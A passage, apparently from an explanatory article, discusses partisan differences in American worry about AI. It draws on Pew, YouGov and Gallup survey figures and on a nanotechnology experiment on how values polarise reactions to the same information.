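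The parties may not have moved that far apart in three months. Pew counted everyone who was more concerned than excited, while YouGov's figures include only people who gave an extreme answer. Two groups can have similar shares of worried people but very different shares of intensely worried people.

Party loyalty does not explain the rise in worry since 2022 well, because Republicans became more wary too. Among the local officials, Republicans' support for regulation rose the most, and Gallup found that trust among Republicans fell from 41% to 35% in the past year, the largest drop of any political group. But politics could matter more from now on. In the nanotechnology experiment, the same balanced information made people with different values disagree more. If voters start to treat AI as a party issue, news of the next restricted model could alarm one side and reassure the other, with little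 change in the national average.
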